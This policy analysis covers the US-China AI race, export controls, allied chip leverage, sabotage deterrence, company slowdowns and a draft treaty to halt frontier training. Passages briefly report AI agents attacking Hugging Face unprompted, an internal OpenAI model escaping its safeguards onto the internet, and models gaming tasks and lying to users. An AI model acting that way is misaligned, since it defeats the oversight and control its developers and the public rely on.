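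Japan's AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, set up an AI headquarters under the prime minister. Under the act, companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses and give guidance. The act contains no fines, so Japan would have to pass new legislation before it could enforce a limit on training. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the act, with the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan would raise the share of people who use AI to 50 percent and later to 80 percent.

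Japan's armed forces want AI partly because they cannot find enough recruits. A 2024 defence ministry policy names seven areas for its use, including target detection, command and control, and uncrewed vehicles. Guidelines from 2025 require closer review of high-risk systems during development, including of whether people can keep control of them. The largest current project is SHIELD, a coastal defence of air, surface and underwater drones that the ministry wants ready by early 2028. The 2026 budget allocates about 100 billion yen to it.

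Japan's main strength is in supplying chipmakers. Its companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to transfer circuit patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply these chemicals for the most advanced chips, and Ajinomoto makes almost all of an insulating film that high-end processors need. If Japan withheld these products, chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and China would struggle to keep producing chips once their stocks ran out.

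Japan has used such power before. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on three chip-making chemicals that South Korea bought mostly from Japan. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running by drawing on stocks, finding other suppliers and developing substitutes at home, and Japan lifted the last of the restrictions in 2023. This suggests that withholding materials brings a temporary advantage and gives the target a strong reason to end its dependence. China has had that reason since 2023, when Japan followed American export controls and began requiring licences to export 23 types of advanced chip-making equipment.

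Controls on equipment also work badly if they don't cover every supplier. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress is adding to its annual defence legislation, would further restrict sales to China of immersion lithography machines, which print circuits through a film of water. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports strong objections from France and from the Netherlands, where the main maker, ASML, is based. Japan's Nikon is the only other established maker. If Washington forced ASML out of the Chinese market and Tokyo left Nikon free to sell there, the restriction would lose much of its effect.

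Japan is unlikely to take China's side on this. Relations have been poor since November 2025, when the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. China told its citizens not to travel to Japan, and in January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japanese military users. The quarrel makes it doubtful that Japan could mediate between the United States and China. It also makes Japan's leverage riskier to use, because Japanese industry still needs Chinese rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

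### South Korea

Of the three countries, South Korea has made the most direct attempt to build large general models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams for a state-backed contest, gave them chips and data, and set a target of 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage advanced from the first round in January 2026. Naver, the country's main search company, failed the originality test because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The test was stricter than Russia's criteria for a "national" model, and it eliminated one of South Korea's strongest companies.

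South Korea may soon have enough compute for much larger models. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 chips over several years, about 50,000 of them for government projects. If those 50,000 are B200s, which can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and run at 40 percent of that speed, they could perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-5 in about 17 days. This makes South Korea the most likely third country to reach the frontier, provided that the United States keeps selling it chips. It isn't there yet, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025, the chips will arrive in stages, and skilled researchers are as scarce as hardware.

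South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, goes further than Japan's law. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI and label realistic AI-generated images and video. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and loans, must manage risks and keep people in charge. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must also assess and reduce safety risks. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 fell about a third short of that threshold and that Kimi K2.5 used only a seventeenth of the threshold amount. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any for at least a year. Even so, South Korea now has a domestic law with a training-compute threshold, which an international agreement on frontier training could use.

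The act does not apply to AI built only for defence or national security. South Korea's armed forces have a strong incentive to automate, because the number of active troops fell by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, while North Korea has more than a million. The defence ministry uses AI for border surveillance and is developing drones that work alongside crewed vehicles. It also plans to train 500,000 soldiers to operate drones. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not remove the threat from North Korea, and Seoul would be unlikely to accept military limits that did not bind Pyongyang.

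South Korea's strongest means of pressure is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Without them, the processor is idle much of the time. Only three companies make the advanced kinds in volume. Two of them, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean and had roughly four-fifths of the market in 2025. The third, Micron, is American. China's CXMT is trying to catch up.

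Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would normally double in a year. If the two South Korean companies stopped selling this memory and nobody could replace them, four-fifths of the new chips could not be built, and the stock would grow by 20 percent instead of 100. That would be a severe slowdown, but installed chips would keep running, and developers could still make progress through better methods. Micron would also expand production as fast as it could.

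South Korea seems very unlikely to stop selling memory chips to everyone, because memory is its most valuable export, Nvidia is the main customer for the advanced kind, and American troops help defend the country. It can much more easily withhold memory from China, and in part it already does, because American rules have covered South Korean high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. But withholding more would still risk a lot, because Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in factories in China, and Beijing could obstruct those factories.

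### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Japan and South Korea have both joined Pax Silica, the US State Department's programme to secure AI's supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had done so by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank on technology policy. A scholar in Singapore told Fortune (2025) that Washington chose Japan and South Korea because they are central to advanced chip manufacturing. Asia Times describes membership as a way for the two governments to keep the Trump administration happy and as permission to pursue national chip projects such as Rapidus, a Japanese manufacturer that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. At the first summit, South Korea's vice foreign minister offered her country's strengths in semiconductors, batteries and energy, according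 to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea, other U.S. partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration* (2025).

On 15 November 2026, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints the full text. It covers the protection of sensitive technology whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and of critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories call this protection "a shared endeavor" and plan working groups, but the text provides for no inspectors or penalties.

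The San Francisco Declaration does not restrain the AI race, because it places no limit on what a signatory may train, deploy or put into a weapon. Two of the five proposed working groups, on "pro-innovation" policy and on AI adoption in key industries, would speed up the signatories' own use of the technology. A third covers "security and resilience", which might come to include model safety, though the text refers only to external threats.

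There is more dispute about whether the coalition is aimed at China. A source familiar with the pact told Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* that it does not single China out and that Pax Silica is not meant to exclude any country. The newspaper says the pact is widely seen as a bloc that leaves China out. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that a complete supply chain among American partners could curtail China's technological expansion. Washington's other actions fit the view that the coalition is aimed at China better than they fit the denial. According to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on the day of the signing to stop Chinese companies from using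 advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the pact by objecting to "exclusive groupings".

Pax Silica therefore organises one side of the race. It may slow China and should help its members go faster. This is likely to worsen the security dilemma, since each step the members take to secure their own supply gives China another reason to build a separate one. It has not prevented talks so far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) notes that American and Chinese officials were discussing how to warn each other of AI accidents in the same weeks, and Beijing went ahead with the summit.

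The coalition could also help enforce an agreement. If the United States and China ever limited frontier training, someone would have to stop chips from being diverted to countries outside the deal. The coalition's governments already share information about smuggling, so they would be well placed to do it. Beijing would accept that arrangement only if they also reported on American companies, and nothing in the declaration suggests that they would.

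### Which countries an agreement needs

Not all five countries have to join a slowdown. Which of them must join depends on what the agreement would limit, and some important countries are not among the five.

| Country | Able to reach the frontier | Able to withhold | Able to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Chip designs, software, equipment | Any agreement |
| China | Yes | Rare earths | Any agreement |
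| Russia | No, for lack of chips | Little | Military limits |
| Japan | Unlikely | Materials, equipment | Limits on inputs |
| South Korea | Possibly, with American chips | High-bandwidth memory | Limits on inputs, by hosting or selling |

A limit on frontier training would at first need only the United States and China. In the first section's five-country stag hunt, any one country could ruin restraint for the rest, which is unrealistic here. If the two leaders stopped and Russia did not, Russia would still lack the chips to overtake them. South Korea would be a more serious concern, but the United States supplies its processors and could make restraint a condition of sale. The United States and China would therefore have little reason to fear being overtaken by Russia or South Korea in the first year or two.

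That changes if a halt lasts. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, and a common estimate is that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the training run that would have taken Yandex's three supercomputers more than four years would take about six months. A halt might slow this progress, because much of it comes from the companies that would be stopping, but published research and Chinese open-weight models would still help other developers. An agreement between two countries could therefore work for a short pause, but one meant to last a decade would need South Korea, Japan and Russia, and probably France, Britain and the Gulf states.

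Countries that can withhold parts can also make an agreement harder to break. A party that wanted to resume development secretly would need new chips, and the best ones require Japanese materials and South Korean memory. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, and the Netherlands matter at least as much. These countries would not have to sign the main agreement as long as their own laws stopped the relevant sales. However, all of them are American partners or depend on American protection. They have withheld goods from China but never from the United States, so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably object that such a system would punish only China's cheating.

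A country outside the deal could most easily spoil it by hosting compute, since a company that cannot train a model at home may be able to rent chips abroad, as Chinese companies have done. The most likely hosts are countries with plenty of power, money and access to American chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. South Korea could join them once Nvidia's chips arrive. Russia has the territory, and Putin has approved data centres in the coal regions of Kuzbass and Yakutia, possibly in disused mines to protect them from drones, according to Glavcom. But Russia is short of chips for its own models and has few to rent out, so it would become a serious host only if China supplied the hardware.

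Russia is indispensable only to limits on military AI. Its models are poor and it has the least to contribute to a slowdown of frontier AI, but it may have the most power to prevent limits on AI weapons because of its army and its willingness to use imperfect systems. The United States could agree with China to keep people in control of certain decisions, but it would be reluctant to give up a faster weapon that Russia was using in Europe. Japan and South Korea would raise the same objection about China and North Korea.

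## The view that the United States must keep its lead

President Trump and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Trump wants to extend the lead as fast as possible, while Amodei would use part of it to slow development at home and then seek an agreement with Beijing. Both rely on export controls to hold China back, and both have to guess what China would do if American companies slowed down.

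### The case for winning

In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). His claim makes sense if a lead in AI lasts, and recursive self-improvement might make it last by continually widening the gap. The leader could then use its advantage to develop better weapons, improve its intelligence gathering and strengthen its economy before anyone caught up.

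Supporters of this view also expect China to cheat on any agreement. A government can hide a training run more easily than a missile silo, and if progress compounds, a few months of secret work might decide the race. They therefore see the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which an agreement would restrain only the side that kept it.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that American companies' technological lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a good argument about hacking, because a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws before an attacker's weaker model finds them. But a lead does not protect against a model that its own developer cannot control.

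The strongest argument for keeping the lead is that falling behind could be a worse mistake than hurrying unnecessarily. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, hurrying will waste some money and cause some accidents. If it brings lasting power, coming second to an authoritarian state could be irreversible. But hurrying also raises the chance that people lose control of AI, which could be irreversible too. Suppose racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by 10 percentage points, and losing control would be five times as bad as a Chinese lead. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the chance of losing control. People who oppose any slowdown have to believe that haste adds very little risk, or that the American lead is so fragile that any caution would lose it.

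The lead is probably less fragile than this view assumes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and argues that safety rules would have too small an effect on the race to matter. That is a good reply to opponents of modest rules, but a slowdown of many months would reduce the lead far more than those rules would.

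### The case for spending part of the lead

Amodei accepts much of the argument for winning but wants to go slower because of two developments in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that act on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally uncontrolled swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

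Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that the United States should not loosen its export controls while it does so.

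Amodei's figures are hard to reconcile. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety research. But he also says democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, which he puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. American companies would have to give up their whole lead to gain even one extra year. He was more optimistic in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* in February 2025, when he talked of using six months of a two-year lead for safety.

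The United States could make room to slow down by lengthening its lead. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from evading chip controls and from distilling American models. Slowing down may also shorten the lead by less than Amodei assumes. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so on that estimate American companies could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American advances to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, and without an agreement. That conclusion depends heavily on how much Chinese companies gain by copying, which nobody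 has measured well.

A harder problem is that no lead may ever feel large enough. Qian writes that several people in Washington told her that tighter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how large a lead would be enough. If no lead is ever enough, Amodei's version of the view becomes the same as Trump's in practice, because the United States never uses its lead to slow down. A commitment in advance to use, for example, every month of lead beyond six for safety work could prevent this, but a president who thinks that winning is everything would have little reason to make one.

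Amodei also faces criticism from people who want a longer halt. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether it would still be undesirable if every relevant country joined. A reliable agreement with China would remove his objection that China would not stop, but it would not change his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

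Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, call for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. OpenAI published their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, hours after Amodei's second essay. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Unlike Amodei's pace, which depends on how far behind China is, these limits would stay in place even if China caught up. Altman and Brockman never mention China, but they do ask for shared standards so that cautious companies do not lose out.

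Altman and Brockman would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to compute, but it depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into pieces, and it misses much of what a model learns in later training. A treaty would therefore need a measure that is harder to dispute. Business Standard notes that neither company has defined the point at which a model becomes too capable to deploy, and that governments would have to decide how to enforce any rule across borders.

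### How export controls work

The United States uses export controls to keep China short of compute. Chinese companies can still get compute legally in three ways: buying American chips, buying Chinese chips or renting chips in another country.

American rules bar Nvidia from selling its best processors to China. Bessent says the H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese customers can buy with a licence. It does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, less than half as many as Nvidia's newer B200. A developer limited to H200s therefore needs more than twice as many chips for the same training run, along with more electricity and networking equipment. Licensing an older chip also serves a commercial purpose, since it keeps some Chinese developers on American hardware and takes customers from Huawei.

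The controls on equipment are meant to stop China from making its own replacements for the chips it cannot buy. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. They can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but each chip takes more steps and more of the chips are faulty.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 restricts the third route, renting chips abroad. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to customers from other restricted countries, including Russia. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers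 it works with. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750.

Those 760 chips are enough for ordinary business but not for frontier training. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would take more than seven months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into Kimi K2.5, and about seven years for GPT-5. The rule treats data centres that share work as a single data centre, so a company cannot split a large run among them. It could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres for experiments and for serving customers.

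The rule makes suppliers do much of the checking. They have to find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. American companies with data centres there are exempt if they report every month. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, or until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

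The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. This gap may prove important, because an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a rented chip was recommending videos or training a language model.

Amodei wants Congress to go further. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence legislation. The MATCH Act covers chip-making equipment, the Chip Security Act would require closer tracking of chips sold abroad, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over sales of advanced chips to China.

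### Whether the controls slow China

The controls have probably slowed China, though by less than the difference in compute implies. The best evidence is the trouble Chinese companies have taken to get around them. A company with enough good chips at home would not need to rent them in Malaysia. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from tighter controls, but the estimates from IFP support the claim. They do not show how much of the American advantage comes from the controls, because American companies have also spent far more on chips.

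The controls have gaps in both hardware and software. American officials suspect that advanced Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that, according to Bessent, four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist, but the Commerce Department had not done so. A rule that relies on suppliers to check their customers will work badly if the government hesitates to act on its own suspicions.

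Distillation partly offsets the chip controls because it saves compute. IFP estimates that distillation alone wins back about half of the 13 months. ChinaTalk reports one campaign, attributed to Alibaba, that involved 151 million exchanges with American models. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes, and can train on those. China's commerce ministry calls the American accusations groundless and says many AI companies use distillation.

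The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build their own supply, and that they are probably many years behind. Both claims may be true. The low orders suggest that Chinese buyers no longer want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as critics of the controls predicted. With so few orders, licensing the H200 is doing little to keep China using American hardware.

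How much this matters depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. According to Astral Codex Ten, China estimates that it needs ten years to catch up in chip production. If AI becomes decisive within three years, Washington gains more than it loses from controls that slow China now and strengthen its chip industry later. If it takes fifteen, the United States will have given up its influence over China's chip supply before the most important period begins.

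### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Export controls slow a rival but cannot stop it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to dominance in AI would frighten its rivals enough that they would sabotage its project, first with spies and cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Because each great power can threaten the others this way, they argue, none can safely race to build superintelligence. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

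Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence because it would invite an attack, and China would have more reason to strike as the programme came closer to success. They still support chip controls and want the United States to stay competitive.

The threat works only if the rival is likely to detect a sprint and likely to stop it. Suppose a state values sole leadership at 10, the present balance at 4 and a sprint ruined by sabotage at 0. If *q* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, sprinting is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, so the threat deters the state only when *q* is above 0.6. If the rival has a 75 percent chance of detecting the sprint and a 75 percent chance of stopping it once detected, *q* is only 0.56. If both chances are 80 percent, *q* is 0.64, just enough to deter.

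In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that detection is good enough. A breakthrough in software may leave no sign that a satellite can see, so a state could miss a real sprint, or could attack because of a false alarm. Stopping a sprint is also difficult. A developer can keep copies of a model in many places and move the work to other data centres, so an attack may only delay the sprint. A missile strike on a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia could also start a war between nuclear powers, which makes the threat of a strike hard to believe.

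Supporters of deterrence through sabotage can reply that deterrence has never needed certainty, and that a large training run requires thousands of people, some of whom a foreign spy could recruit. This makes covert sabotage a believable threat but not a stable one, because AI improves gradually and no obvious event marks the point at which a rival should act. The threat may make both governments more cautious, but relying on it as the main restraint would be dangerous.

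### What companies have done alone

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they could not know whether other companies were as careful.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident. It will last at least six weeks, and longer if he is not satisfied with progress on safety. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are joining them.

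WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 percent of a 12-month lead, 17 percent of an 8-month lead (the longest that CAISI measured), and 23 percent of a 6-month lead.

These percentages overstate what the United States has given up. Anthropic is still running smaller experiments, which will make up some of the time. Other American companies can also keep training, and if one of them has a model as good as Anthropic's, the national lead need not shrink at all. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, even if the company lost six whole weeks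 of a year, the other 46 would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

Anthropic has also adopted a limit on recursive self-improvement. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to commercial pressure. That seems right, since a company that waited 90 days alone would give its competitors an advantage.

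Waiting to use a new model delays progress by less than the full wait because researchers can keep using the previous one. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, the work they do during a 90-day wait would have taken 75 days with it, so they lose 15 days. In a 14-day wait they lose little more than two. If the new model would make them twice as fast, they lose 45 days and 7 days respectively. The limit therefore delays progress only slightly while AI adds little to research, and delays it more as self-improvement speeds up. This makes the rule well designed at 60 to 90 days, but mostly symbolic at 14.

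Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16 percent on the day the delay was announced, though the rise may have had other causes. A company can probably withstand a six-week delay, but it is much less likely to accept one of six months unless the law makes its competitors wait too.

### Whether China would follow

Chinese officials have attacked the American proposals to slow AI development without saying whether China would match a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. He was responding to a question about calls by Amodei, Elon Musk and others, according to *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* in Global Times, a state newspaper. The commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.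 A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Beijing's bad reaction is understandable because, in addition to a slowdown, Amodei asked Washington to refuse China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's point of view, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's compute at the same time. The official reaction is therefore good evidence that China rejects Amodei's package as a whole, but weak evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown on equal terms, which the package did not offer.

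Senior Chinese advisers were more specific at a forum in Hong Kong in December. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes their remarks. Its headline calls them leaders, but none of them speaks for the government. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with their own interests.

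Gao would still accept restrictions on AI that could exceed its design limits or rewrite its own goals. Amodei worries about similar risks from recursive self-improvement, and Altman and Brockman want their thresholds to prevent similar risks. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. A narrow limit on self-improving AI might therefore find some support in Beijing, but a general slowdown would not.

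China might also slow down without an agreement. If ChinaTalk is right about how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones, slower progress in the United States would leave them with less to copy, and tighter rules on renting chips would make it harder for them to use the time to catch up. That would protect the American lead for a while, but it would give Beijing no reason to restrain itself once it had enough chips of its own.

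The United States could better test what China wants by offering to loosen chip controls in return for a matched delay. Neither Trump nor Amodei proposes this, because Trump does not want a delay and Amodei does not want to loosen the controls.

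## The view that rivals should agree to halt or limit frontier development

Some researchers propose that the United States and China both stop building more powerful AI models, and that China get easier access to American chips, under inspection. Neither Trump nor Amodei offers this version of the trade. The researchers do not expect the two governments to trust each other, but they argue that no country would gain from winning a race to build an AI that it could not control.

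### Why the winner might gain nothing

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption, common in arguments for racing, that the winner will control what it builds. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, doubt that companies will solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence. Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and they cannot tell what its goals are by inspecting it. Current models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite efforts to stop them. A superintelligence that escaped control would threaten people in both the United States and China, whichever country built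 it.

Restraint can serve each country's own interest, but the level of risk that justifies it depends on how likely the country thinks it is to win. Suppose a state values winning at 10, mutual restraint at 4, losing at 0 and a disaster at −10. With an even chance of winning, it should prefer restraint once the risk of disaster exceeds about 7 percent. A state that is 90 percent sure of winning should keep racing until the risk passes 26 percent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, which is high enough to justify restraint for the first state but not the second.

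The argument is therefore weakest in Washington, which believes it is well ahead. It is stronger if a government thinks extinction is far worse than victory is good. If a disaster is valued at −100, even a country confident of its lead should stop once the risk of disaster reaches 5 percent. A halt would also delay mass unemployment and new kinds of weapons, so a government could support one without expecting AI to escape control.

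### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty and describe its numbers as guesses. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. The council could add members later. A technical body under the council would run inspections. In an emergency, this body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

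Other countries would join without a vote on the council. Japan and South Korea would have to accept monitoring of their chip-making equipment and memory factories, so they would have good reason to ask for a seat. Russia might ask for one too. Scher and colleagues accept that militarily powerful states will join only if the treaty serves their interests. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

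The main limits apply to the total number of operations in a training run. The last column shows how long a run of that size would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
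| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than ten weeks |

These limits are strict. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times the maximum training compute and GPT-5 about 66 times. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

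Within 120 days, members would have to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Companies would still own their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals, but it is about 47 times stricter than the American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and production would stop wherever they could not track them.

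The rules would normally let members sell each other AI chips, so China would benefit from being able to buy American ones to run existing models. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both council members, so Washington could keep blocking the machines China wants most. The treaty would also freeze Chinese models about half a year behind American ones. A Chinese negotiator might therefore ask for time to catch up first, which Washington would refuse.

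The treaty would restrict research as well as hardware, because better algorithms would otherwise weaken its limits on hardware. If algorithms keep improving at their recent rate, a model that takes two years to train on 16 H100 chips today would take less than three months on the same chips two years from now. Scher and colleagues would ban work that makes general AI models more capable, along with work that would help violators evade monitoring. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The ban would still be hard to define, because a way to run a chatbot more cheaply may also make a stronger model cheaper to train.

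Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and would need permission to buy other advanced chips. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take steps to "disrupt" the project. This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect, but has the advantage that every government would know from the published limit what would provoke it. Disruption would still risk war if the violator had nuclear weapons.

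### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would let development go much further before stopping it. In July 2026 it published a scenario called Plan A, which follows a US-China agreement year by year. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. They then regulate frontier AI together. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, calls this arrangement its linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. AI keeps improving quickly under supervision until about 2035, when models match human geniuses. Development then pauses while researchers use those models to work on alignment, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

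Both countries would keep their chips in audited data centres and let each other check them. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary on a news site, reports that the system would track 98.5 percent of chips and that the technology to run it without mutual trust would take one or two years to develop. For every 10 million chips in the world, 150,000 would go untracked, probably enough to train a current frontier model if one government had them all. The plan is much safer if the untracked chips belong to many small owners.

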